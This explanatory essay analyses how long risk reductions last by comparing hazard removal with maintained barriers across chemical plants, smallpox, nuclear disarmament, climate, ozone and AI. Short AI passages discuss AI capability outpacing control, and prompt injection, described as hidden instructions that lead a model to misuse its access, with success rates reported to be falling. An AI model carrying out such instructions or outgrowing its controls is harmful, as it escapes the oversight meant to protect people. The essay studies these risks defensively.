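# How long reductions in risk last: removed hazards, maintained barriers and surviving knowledge in AI, nuclear, biological and climate risk

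## What it means for a reduction in risk to last

The persistence of a reduction in risk is how long its effect lasts. People who work on nuclear weapons, epidemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) all try to make catastrophe less likely, but the reductions they achieve vary greatly in persistence.

Suppose a town keeps a tank of toxic gas beside its waterworks. A leak on a still night could kill several hundred people, and the council can afford only one remedy. It can empty the tank, with nobody left who knows how to make the gas. It can leave the gas in place, put up a fence and pay a guard. Or it can empty the tank but leave the recipe in the public library, where a competent chemist could follow it in a few months. Any of these may reduce the danger by about the same amount at first. Thirty years later, the fence may have rusted and the guard's job may have been cut to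 save money, or a new council may have used the recipe to make the gas again.

The gas is the hazard, the thing that can do the harm. Emptying the tank is hazard removal, a term that also covers shrinking a hazard or replacing it with something less dangerous. The fence and the guard are barriers, a term for anything that stands between a hazard and harm while the hazard still exists. The wages and repairs that keep barriers working are barrier maintenance. The recipe is enabling knowledge, which is what people must know to create or recreate a hazard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. It uses "hazard" more widely, for any event or activity that could cause harm. The narrower sense suits the question of persistence better because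 a town can destroy a tankful of gas, but not an event that hasn't happened yet.

This division into removed hazards, maintained barriers and surviving knowledge appears to have no single founding text, and it draws on several fields. In process engineering, Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* contrasts plants that avoid a hazard with plants that add protective equipment to control it. In disease control, Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* ranks achievements from control up to extinction, partly by whether health workers must keep up their measures. On nuclear disarmament, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, expect the knowledge of how to build the weapons to outlive the last weapon by many generations. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, are less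 sure, because much of a designer's skill is tacit, meaning that people pass it on by practice and have not fully written it down. Injury prevention has an older, related scheme, the ten strategies that the physician William Haddon published in 1973. The first, as Runyan and Baker recount in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, is to keep anyone from gathering the dangerous energy.

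Real companies have faced a choice like the town's. In 1984 a leak at Bhopal in India of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make other chemicals, drew attention to how many such materials companies stored for convenience. Many firms then cut their stocks drastically, according to Kletz.

### Durability, size, certainty and irreversibility

It is easy to mistake a large gain for a lasting one. In a technical report for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder factor the value of any state of affairs into its significance, which is its average value per unit of time, and its persistence, which is how long it lasts. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, applies a similar separation to the risk of human extinction. Let $r_t$ be the probability of catastrophe in period $t$. An action that removes a fraction $f$ of the risk changes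 this to

$$r'_t = (1-f)\,r_t$$

for $P$ periods, after which the risk returns to its old path. Here $f$ is the size of the gain and $P$ its persistence. In Muñoz Morán's illustration the risks in successive periods are 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. An action with $f = 0.5$ and $P = 3$ turns them into 0.25, 0.25, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so that from the fourth period on the danger is the same as if nobody had acted.

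The same arithmetic applies to the town. Suppose the chance of a deadly leak is 1% a year. A guard who halves that risk for ten years takes off half a percentage point a year, or five points in total. A thicker tank wall that cuts the risk by only a tenth, but for fifty years, takes off a tenth of a point a year, which also adds up to five points. A council that looks only at next year's figures will think the guard is five times as effective. This mistake matters more over longer periods. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of Muñoz Morán's work, concludes that reducing extinction risk has very great value only where persistence is relatively high, which it says could be implausible.

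How long a gain counts also depends on what would have happened without it. If the firm that owns the tank was going to close in three years anyway, emptying the tank today adds three years of safety, no matter how long it stays empty. MacAskill and colleagues treat how much of the value depended on somebody's choice as a separate question, which they call contingency.

How certain a reduction in risk is also differs from how long it lasts. The council might install a new kind of scrubber to neutralise escaping gas. Its engineers think the design has a 50% chance of working at all, but if it does, it will work for forty years. The guard's effect this year is close to certain, but his contract runs out in December. In practice the two ideas are easy to confuse because the length of a gain is usually uncertain too. One of Muñoz Morán's examples is a law restricting the computing power available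 for AI, which its supporters expect a later government to overturn after about five years. That could mean the law is sure to stand for exactly five years, or that it has a one-in-five chance of repeal every year. The average lifetime is five years in both cases, so reporting only the average hides the spread in the second case. A fifth of such laws would be gone after one year, and about a third ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) would still be in force after the fifth.

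People who want a reduction in risk to be permanent look for strict irreversibility, but almost nothing meets that standard. Cliff and colleagues start from the dictionary sense of irreversible, which is that nobody can undo it. Whether a step can be undone doesn't settle how long the reduction in risk lasts. A factory's empty gas tank can be refilled, yet it may stay empty for a century because nobody wants the gas. If the council blows up the tank, nobody can reverse that, but the factory may buy a new one in the spring, and the reduction will have lasted one winter.

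Cliff and colleagues therefore grade disarmament by how costly and difficult it would be to reverse. A related measure is reversal time, the time needed to restore a removed hazard once someone decides to do so. It can be short even for a heavily publicised concession. The disabling of North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon, for example, was meant to put a restart about a year away. When the reversal time is short, a change of mind can quickly undo the reduction in risk, but the reduction can still last if no one changes their mind.

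### Three ways to lose a gain

The first is lapse, the end of a barrier through neglect, repeal or expiry. A smoke alarm lapses when its battery goes flat, even though nobody decided to do without an alarm and it looks much as it did when it worked. Kletz gives the industrial example of fire insulation, which nobody has to switch on but which can fall off, or be removed for maintenance and never replaced. A barrier's lapse rate is the probability that it lapses in a given year, so the law with a one-in-five yearly chance of repeal has a lapse rate of 20%.

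Deliberate reversal brings back a hazard that someone had removed, as when a family sells its motorcycle after a near miss and buys another two summers later. The hazard returns because someone has reconsidered, perhaps with good reasons, and not because anything has worn out. Repealing a law is also deliberate, but it belongs under lapse because it ends a barrier against a hazard that was there all along. For nuclear weapons, Cliff and colleagues hold that even a fully disarmed state can rearm if it has the political will and the resources, and that a change of leadership or a new threat to the state's existence might create the will. Enabling knowledge mainly affects the means to reverse, rather than the will. If the recipe is in the library, a council that wants its gas back may have to wait a few months, whereas without it the chemists would have to begin with research and might fail.

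Overtaking is harder to see, because it can happen while everyone does their job. It is the loss of a gain because the hazard outgrows a barrier that is still in place. Suppose a garden fence keeps a puppy away from the postman. The fence is 80 centimetres high and the puppy can clear 50. The owner adds 5 centimetres to the fence every month, but the puppy's jump improves by 10. After six months the fence is 110 centimetres high and the puppy can clear it, even though the owner never stopped raising it.

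What decides the matter is the difference between two rates of growth, and the people who maintain a barrier usually control only one of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* puts this formally for AI. Let $C_{\rm AI}$ stand for AI capability, $C_{\rm control}$ for the capacity to control it, and $G$ for the gap between them. Then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \frac{dC_{\rm AI}}{dt} - \frac{dC_{\rm control}}{dt},$$

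so the gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even if control is also improving. The same subtraction holds for sudden steps, such as the replacement of one model by another, and a single large step could use up a margin that had looked comfortable.

The formula requires both quantities to be on one fixed scale. Fences and jumps can both be measured in centimetres, but it is much harder to find a common scale for an AI model's skill at finding software flaws and a company's skill at stopping misuse of the model. A barrier can also keep working while the hazard grows faster than the barrier does. The fence held for six months while the dog gained on it, because it began with 30 centimetres to spare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that the equation follows from how one represents the problem, and that only measurements could establish that capabilities are outpacing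 control.

Some gains are more exposed to these losses than others. An empty tank needs no upkeep and holds nothing that could grow, so it isn't vulnerable to lapse or overtaking, and the gain is undone only if somebody decides to refill the tank. A guarded tank can lose its protection through lapse, if the council stops paying the guard, or through overtaking, if the factory installs a tank five times the size and the guard's rounds stay the same. An audit of the guard's timesheets would detect only the lapse. To detect overtaking, an inspector has to measure the hazard as well as the barrier, and do so again each time the hazard changes.

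### The question for AI

In AI, weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights its developer has published for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights once they are published. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run models. A safeguard is a measure that protects against harm from an AI system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, so most safeguards are barriers.

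There is some reason to suspect that gains in AI safety don't last as long as gains in other fields. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* contrasts the most advanced AI with older high-risk industries, where safety practices developed gradually as people learned from accidents. According to the paper, AI capabilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards exist, and some accidents might be too large to learn from.

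There is also some evidence that safeguards have improved. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time, though it remained relatively high. The safeguards may not have improved fast enough, because the models also became more capable over the same period, and a successful attack on a more capable model can do more damage.

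Reductions in AI risk might also be short-lived for ordinary reasons, such as a company dropping a safety promise or a parliament repealing an AI law. These are cases of lapse, which happens in other fields too, so they don't make AI a special case. That claim needs evidence that overtaking is faster or more common in AI than in other fields, or that fewer AI hazards can be removed. It also needs a fair comparison. A chatbot filter should be compared with a vaccination programme or an arms treaty, which also need upkeep, because any barrier would look fragile compared with the complete removal of a hazard.

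## Removing the hazard itself

Chemical engineers call hazard removal inherently safer design. The idea owes most to Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British company ICI, who in 1977 gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Kletz thought the best way to prevent a dangerous leak was to hold so little of the material that it would hardly matter if all of it escaped. He later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that if the Bhopal plant had used its methyl isocyanate as fast as it made it, there would have been a few kilograms in a pipeline instead of 100 tonnes in a tank.

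*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) describes four methods, of which the simplest is to use less of the hazardous material. A European company used to store many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, but then built a unit that made the gas on demand with no storage. Designers can also substitute a safer material, as when a swimming pool replaces its cylinders of chlorine gas with a solid disinfectant. If the material can't be replaced, they may be able to use a less hazardous form of it. Using a 28% solution of ammonia in water instead of pure ammonia can reduce the distance that a dangerous cloud travels after a leak by a factor of up to ten.

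The last method is to simplify. One of Kletz's examples is a translucent plastic storage tank, which lets the operator see the liquid level without relying on a gauge that might be broken. Simplifying fits the idea of hazard removal less well than the other methods, because it removes chances to make a mistake but leaves the material in place.

### The nitroglycerine reactor

Kletz's best-known example is the manufacture of nitroglycerine, an explosive made by reacting glycerine with acid. The old method used stirred pots that held about a tonne. Operators had to watch the temperature closely, and sat on one-legged stools so that they would fall over if they dozed off. Even so, the temperature sometimes rose out of control and the pot exploded.

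Kletz thought most engineers would have added instruments to measure temperature and pressure, with automatic valves to stop the flow or increase the cooling. The plant would then have depended less on its operators and more on the people who design, install, test and maintain such equipment, who also make mistakes. The nitroglycerine engineers instead asked why the reactor had to hold so much. The usual answer was that the reaction is slow, but they realised that the molecules react quickly once they meet and only the mixing is slow.

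They therefore designed a small reactor that mixes very fast. Acid rushes through it and creates a partial vacuum, which sucks in the glycerine from the side. The residence time, which is how long the material spends inside, fell from 120 minutes to 2. In a reactor that runs steadily, the mass inside is

$$M = Q\,\tau,$$

where $Q$ is the mass flowing through per minute and $\tau$ is the residence time. A tonne held for 120 minutes corresponds to a flow of about 8.3 kilograms a minute. At the same flow, a residence time of 2 minutes needs only about 17 kilograms in the reactor. Kletz gives the actual figure as about one kilogram for roughly the same output, so the shorter residence time can't account for the whole reduction.

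The control system also needs little upkeep. If the acid stops flowing, the vacuum disappears and the glycerine stops too, without any valve or sensor having to work. But Kletz called the process safer rather than safe. The operator still needed a blast wall, and the factory still made about as much nitroglycerine as before, which somebody had to store and transport.

### Why removal lasts longer than protection

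When engineers can't remove a hazard, they turn to barriers, which Kletz and Hendershot rank by how much they depend on equipment and people. Hendershot illustrates the ranking with a lawnmower. A string trimmer has no sharp blade, so it is inherently safer. The metal deck over a mower's blade is a passive barrier, which works by being there. A switch that stops the blade when the user lets go of the handle is active, because the switch has to operate. Telling the user to wear steel-toed shoes is procedural. Protection usually becomes less reliable in that order, though Hendershot allows for exceptions.

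Companies often work through the list backwards because writing another instruction costs less than adding equipment, which costs less than rebuilding an existing plant. They can fail to remove a hazard even when doing so would save money. Kletz describes a compact rotating machine for separating liquids that could halve the cost of distillation equipment. Managers hesitated to adopt it because the saving was small compared with the cost of a whole project, and an unfamiliar machine might delay production.

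Removing a hazard can also introduce a different one. Early refrigerators used toxic substances such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither toxic nor flammable but turned out to damage the environment. Hendershot concludes that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Some later home refrigerators again used a flammable gas, isobutane, but as little as 120 grams of it.

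### From control to extinction

Public health uses a five-step scale for how far the removal of a disease has gone. Specialists distinguished the steps in March 1997 at the Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases, and Dowdle describes each with an example.

| Step | What people have achieved | Must they keep intervening? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Less disease, down to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
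| Elimination of disease | No cases of the disease in a defined area | Yes | Tetanus in newborn babies |
| Elimination of infection | No infections with the agent in a defined area | Yes, to stop it re-establishing itself | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in laboratories | Nothing is left to act against | None |

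Only eradicating a disease ends the need for intervention. A country with no measles has done much better than one with a few thousand cases a year, but both must keep vaccinating because a single traveller can bring the virus back. The bacterium that causes tetanus lives in soil, so a country where no babies catch the disease still has to protect each new generation. Every earlier step, including the elimination of infection, relies on maintained barriers.

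The labels were disputed almost at once. In the *Post-Conference Small Group Report* of a June 1998 meeting in Atlanta, Cochi, de Quadros, Dowdle and colleagues suggested dropping the word "elimination", which means the same as "eradication" in many languages. They proposed the terms control, eradication and extinction, and allowed for eradication within a region. Under their definition, health workers could stop their measures only once there was no longer a risk of importing the disease, so the distinction still depended on whether measures could stop.

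The last known natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus that causes it, variola, still exists in two authorised repositories, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia. WHO's member states decided in 1996 that the stocks should be destroyed in June 1999, but have since kept the stocks for research, officially as a temporary measure.

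These stocks still need barriers. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* describes a duty to inspect both sites every two years, and WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists visits to the Russian site in November 2025 and the American one in April and May 2026. WHO also keeps an emergency stockpile of vaccine, according to PreventionWeb. Eradication ended the need for routine worldwide vaccination but left the much smaller job of guarding and inspecting the stocks. Even destroying them might not remove the hazard permanently, since scientists can now synthesise some viruses from their genetic sequence.

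### Three tests of a removal

The chemical and medical cases suggest three tests for any claim that a hazard has been removed. The removal should be complete, it should be verifiable, and the need that the hazard served should either have disappeared or be met in another way.

How complete a removal is depends on how much of the hazard is left and in what form. Smallpox no longer infects anyone, but two known stocks of the virus remain. The nitroglycerine reactor still holds about a kilogram, which is much safer than a tonne but could still kill someone standing beside it. A partial removal like this can be worth as much as many barriers, as long as nobody describes it as total.

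Verification matters because people can be honestly mistaken about what they still have. In 2014 scientists preparing to move a laboratory near Washington found old vials labelled "variola" in an unused part of a storage room. The vials appeared to date from the 1950s, according to CIDRAP's *Decades-old smallpox samples turn up in federal lab*. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reports that two of the six contained live virus. Live smallpox had therefore remained outside the official repositories, unknown to anyone in charge, for more than thirty years after eradication was declared. WHO officials watched the vials being destroyed in February 2015, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Showing that no other forgotten vials exist is much harder than witnessing the destruction of known ones, and no search can settle it completely.

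The test of need is whether anyone will want the hazard back. Almost nobody had a use for circulating smallpox, so there was little demand for its return. People did want refrigeration, so a ban on CFCs would have been hard to sustain without another way to keep food cold. Sometimes the same property makes a hazard both dangerous and useful. Petrol's flammability makes it dangerous but also lets it power a car, so a substitute that doesn't burn has to do that in some other way.

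### Nuclear warheads

The reduction in the world's nuclear warheads is the largest removal of a weapon hazard in this comparison to which these tests apply, and it passes none of them fully. The stock peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). By January 2026 about 12,187 remained (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI). That is a fall of 83%, most of which took place in the 1990s.

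The total number of warheads fell by 54 between January 2025 and January 2026, because retired warheads fell by 185 while usable stockpiles rose by 131, to about 9,745. Russia accounts for 91 of the additional usable warheads, an increase that Kristensen and Korda attribute largely to revising their own estimate of its shorter-range forces. The other 40 are in China, India and North Korea.

When the military retires a warhead, it stops counting the weapon as available for use but leaves it more or less intact. Dismantling the warhead means taking it apart. Disposing of its material goes further, putting the plutonium or uranium into a form that weapon makers can't readily use.

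Retirement is the easiest of these to reverse. In 2010 the British government said it would reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads. In 2021 it announced a ceiling of 260 instead, and Kristensen and Korda think Britain will probably return its retired warheads to the stockpile. Russia has about 1,020 retired warheads that it has yet to dismantle. At the estimated rate of 50 to 200 a year, this would take about five to twenty years, even if it retired no more.

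Dismantling a nuclear weapon leaves its most valuable parts behind. The United States stores nearly 20,000 plutonium pits, the cores of these weapons, at its Pantex plant in Texas. That is more than all the assembled warheads in the world. A state with stored pits still has to build or refurbish the rest of the weapon, but it can skip the slow work of producing plutonium.

Disposal has made less progress. In an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that about 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium are in weapons or available for them. The United States plans to dilute about 16 tonnes of its uranium into less enriched fuel, which would remove the hazard in Kletz's sense of using a milder form. Russia instead pledged not to use 25 tonnes of plutonium from weapons for military purposes. This pledge was a barrier that left the hazard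 in place, because the plutonium stayed in storage, and a Russian law of October 2025 may have ended the pledge.

Verification is also weak. The United States stopped publishing its dismantlement figures under the first Trump administration. The Biden administration later released the missing numbers, which were far lower than outside experts had assumed. The country dismantled only 184 warheads in 2020. Russian figures are estimates, and analysts lost another source of data when the New START arms treaty expired in February 2026.

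States also still see a need for nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and France announced in March 2026 that it would increase its number of warheads. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), states are relying more on nuclear weapons, and the world total is likely to start rising as dismantlement slows and deployment speeds up. Substitution is little help because governments want the weapons for their destructive power. Disarmament on this scale has lasted about forty years so far, but the governments that carried it out kept the materials to rearm and still have reasons to do so.

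### Carbon dioxide in the air

Carbon dioxide is easier in one respect, since hardly anyone burns coal for the sake of the gas. People want the energy, and solar panels or nuclear reactors can supply it without adding much to the hazard. The difficulty is that the hazard is a stock that has built up over more than a century. If $S$ is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = E - U - R,$$

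where $E$ is what people emit each year, $U$ is the net amount that oceans and land take up naturally, and $R$ is what people deliberately remove.

People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and nature absorbs about half, so the amount in the air grows by some 20 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fell by a tenth and natural uptake stayed the same, it would still grow by about 16 billion tonnes a year. It shrinks only when natural and deliberate removal together exceed emissions. If emissions stopped, oceans and plants would go on absorbing some of the excess, but a substantial part would stay in the air for thousands of years.

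A temporary cut in emissions can have a lasting effect. Suppose a government taxes carbon for five years and its successor repeals the tax. Emissions return to their old path, but the carbon dioxide avoided in those five years stays out of the air unless somebody later burns the fuel that the tax kept in the ground.

Deliberate removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Smith, Geden and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this removes around 2 billion tonnes a year, almost all of it through planting and managing forests. Newer methods account for only about 1.3 million tonnes of that. How long the carbon must stay stored depends on what the removal is meant to offset. *Durability of carbon dioxide removal is critical for Paris climate goals* (Brunner, Hausfather and Knutti, 2024) found that storage for less than 1,000 years is not enough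 to neutralise continuing fossil emissions in a net-zero world.

Carbon storage can meet that standard in some kinds of rock, which turn the gas into a solid. At the CarbFix site in Iceland, engineers dissolved carbon dioxide in water and injected it into basalt, a volcanic rock that reacts with it. Matter, Stute and colleagues (2016) added chemical tracers to the water to measure how much carbon was lost before it reached a monitoring well. They calculated that more than 95% of the injected carbon had turned into carbonate minerals in less than two years. Because these minerals are solid and do not leak, this is about as close to complete removal as carbon storage can get.

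Most geological projects instead inject compressed carbon dioxide into porous rock beneath a layer that seals it in. The gas still exists, and the seal is a passive barrier. Alcalde, Flude and colleagues (2018) modelled such storage and estimated that a well-regulated site would most likely keep more than 98% of its carbon dioxide for 10,000 years. With poor regulation, the figure was about 78%. These figures come from a model because the oldest large project, Sleipner off Norway, began only in 1996. Wells are a known weak point. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency alleged that fluid at a storage site in Decatur, Illinois, had moved into rock outside the permitted zone.

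Forests are much less secure, because a fire can return decades of stored carbon to the air in a few days. California's carbon market holds back some of the credits that forest owners earn, as insurance against such losses over 100 years. Badgley, Chay and colleagues (2022) found that wildfires in the programme's first ten years had used up at least 95% of the credits set aside for a century of fire risk. A burnt forest can grow back and take up the carbon again, but only if current and future owners leave the land as forest.

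## Barriers that work only while they are kept up

People often leave a hazard in place because they need it or can't agree to give it up, and sometimes because they didn't look for an alternative in time. Mansfield and Cassidy, in *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*, reviewed how chemical and nuclear companies approached safety and found that many began their safety studies only at the detailed design stage, when it was too late to change the process. After that point, a plant's safety depends on barriers against the hazards that remain.

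### Walls, alarms and rules

The passive, active and procedural barriers in Hendershot's ranking need different kinds of upkeep. He gives examples from chemical plants in *Rethink your approach to process safety* (Chemical Processing, 2007). A dike that would hold a spill from a tank of flammable liquid is passive. A switch near the top of the tank that stops the pump before it overflows is active. A rule that a supervisor must weigh an ingredient a second time before an operator adds it to a reactor is procedural.

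The dike needs the least upkeep. Someone has to check it now and then for cracks and for holes cut to fit new pipes.

The switch needs regular tests, because a broken switch looks the same as a working one until the tank is nearly full. Suppose it breaks at random $\lambda$ times a year, and a technician tests it every $T$ years and repairs any fault. On average a breakdown happens about halfway between two tests, so the fraction of time for which the switch is out of action is roughly

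$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

as long as breakdowns are rare. A switch that breaks once in ten years is out of action about 5% of the time if the technician tests it yearly, and about 0.4% of the time if the tests are monthly.

Testing a safety switch helps only if the technician leaves it in working order. In 2005 petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England and exploded. The tank's high-level switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. According to the British regulators' report *Buncefield* (2011), the people who installed and maintained the switch didn't know what the padlock was for and hadn't fitted one, so the switch didn't work.

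Rules need the most attention. Managers have to train each new recruit, check that people follow the procedure and give them enough time to do so. Otherwise a supervisor who trusts the operator may start signing the form without weighing anything. Hendershot thinks keeping up the management systems behind all these protections may be the biggest challenge in process safety. Even the dike depends on those systems, since somebody has to remember to inspect it.

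### Why success can erode a barrier

When a barrier works well, people see its drawbacks but not the harm it prevents. Parents who have never met a child with measles may worry more about the vaccine than about the disease. A manager whose plant hasn't had a spill for twenty years may wonder why it still pays for inspections. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down part of the Voting Rights Act, partly because conditions had improved. In her dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared this to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

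Sometimes a barrier is no longer needed because the hazard has gone. Countries that ended routine smallpox vaccination were right to do so, because the virus no longer circulated. But countries can't tell from a low number of injuries whether a hazard has gone or a barrier is holding it back, since injuries are low in both cases. They have to measure the hazard itself, and keep up that measurement too.

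The ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, is a current example. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was one of the smallest in decades. But the World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the network of ground stations tracking the layer's recovery is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) mentions ageing instruments and the closure of a calibration centre in Japan, but doesn't blame complacency. Still, one good year is not a good reason to stop measuring. In 2026 the weather caused a greater loss of ozone, although the long-term recovery is still on track, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere.

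### The return of CFC-11

The main barrier protecting the ozone layer is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone. One of them is CFC-11, which manufacturers used in insulating foam. The treaty banned production of CFC-11 from 2010. Large amounts remained in old foam and cooling equipment, which leak slowly, so scientists expected emissions to decline steadily as the remaining gas escaped.

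Two independent networks measure the gas at remote sites around the world. Scientists can work out total emissions from these measurements without relying on reports from factories or governments. If $B$ is the amount of CFC-11 in the air, $E$ is yearly emissions and $\tau$ is the average time the gas survives in the air, then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = E - \frac{B}{\tau}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = \frac{dB}{dt} + \frac{B}{\tau}.$$

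CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for roughly 50 years on average, so about 2% of it breaks down each year. Its concentration fell by 0.8% a year between 2002 and 2012, so new emissions were replacing about 1.2% of the gas each year. Between 2014 and 2018 the concentration fell by only 0.5% a year, so emissions must have been replacing about 1.5%. Emissions had therefore risen by about a quarter relative to the amount in the air, even though the concentration was still falling.

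Scientists also noticed that the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*). The increase began in 2013, but researchers did not report it publicly until 2018.

More detailed calculations by Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, put average emissions at 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 and 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018. The increase of 13,000 tonnes understates the violation, because emissions should have been falling. Montzka and colleagues estimate that emissions were 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year higher than they would have been with the expected decline. Factories probably made even more than that, since most of the gas used in foam stays there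 at first.

Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, looked for the source of the extra CFC-11 by combining frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how the wind carries pollution. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the increase in eastern China accounts for about 60% of the global increase, give or take 40 percentage points. Nobody has located the rest, partly because few regions have stations close enough to trace emissions this way.

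By 2019 global emissions had fallen to 52,000 tonnes, 26% less than in 2018. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* describes the episode as the first known substantive violation of the treaty. It reports that the treaty's members called for immediate action and that China announced new inspections and stricter enforcement.

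Montzka and colleagues think that enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall. The evidence is not conclusive, because Chinese inspectors found little illegal production compared with what the atmospheric measurements implied. Production may also have begun to fall before the world heard about the problem, since Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, infer that it declined there during 2017–2018. They say only that timely reporting and the response in China "perhaps" prevented a long delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

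### What made the ban repairable

Illegal production of CFC-11 was unusually hard to hide because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere and lasts for decades, so production in one province affected measurements on the other side of the world. The ban was a procedural barrier that anyone with a factory could break without reporting it, but the monitoring didn't depend on producers reporting honestly. Once researchers had found the main source, a government had the authority to act against it, and foam makers could use other chemicals.

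The harm also built up slowly enough to leave time for repairs, because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas people release over many years. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the excess up to 2019 will delay the layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. By contrast, a toxic leak from a storage tank can kill people before anyone knows a barrier has failed.

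The repair wasn't complete, however, because inspectors can shut an illegal factory quickly but can't easily collect the foam it has already sold. Montzka and colleagues estimate that illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 in foam. According to researchers at the University of Bristol, the gas that remains in buildings and appliances will seep out over the coming decades.

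Monitoring doesn't always lead to repair. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when factories make a common refrigerant, and the Montreal Protocol now covers it too. Dulguerov and colleagues report that atmospheric measurements put emissions in 2023 at about 14,200 tonnes, while known sources should have produced only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes. The gap has persisted for years, and nobody knows where the extra gas is coming from. After the CFC-11 episode, the treaty's members began planning more regional monitoring, which could help trace such emissions.

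Better enforcement also can't close a gap in the treaty's rules, which let factories make ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials for other products. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* summarises a projection by Reimann, Western and colleagues that 3.6% of these chemicals will escape, seven times an earlier estimate. Without new measures, these permitted leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, a longer delay than from the illegal CFC-11.

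### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the most widely studied version, aircraft would release sulphur compounds high in the atmosphere, where they would form fine reflective particles. Most of these particles would fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep flying. Carbon dioxide would stay in the air for far longer, and its concentration would keep rising if emissions continued.

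Geoengineering is an extreme case of a barrier that needs upkeep, because the harm from stopping grows with each year it works. When factories broke the CFC-11 ban for about six years, they released about six years' worth of extra gas. By contrast, if geoengineering stopped suddenly after sixty years of rising emissions, much of the warming it had held back would arrive within a decade or two, which researchers call termination shock.

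Matthews and Caldeira (2007), in *Transient climate–carbon simulations of planetary geoengineering*, found that if geoengineering stopped, the Earth could warm up to 20 times as fast as it was warming in 2007. The rate then was about 0.2°C per decade, so it could reach about 4°C per decade. This is a severe case because it assumes that emissions keep growing while geoengineering is in place.

*The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 climate models. In each, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year for 50 years while a slightly dimmer sun cancelled the warming. When the sun then returned to full strength, every model showed rapid warming. The models differed on some of the effects, such as the change in plant growth.

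These studies show what would happen after a sudden stop, but not how likely one is. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that people have overestimated the danger. A shock would happen only if geoengineering were masking a lot of warming and then stopped for good. If an attack or a storm destroyed the equipment, the particles already in the air would give operators some months to restart. Parker and Irvine conclude that the system could survive all but the most extreme catastrophes if it had backup equipment and just a few countries agreed to run it. Governments could also end the programme safely by phasing out the cooling over several decades.

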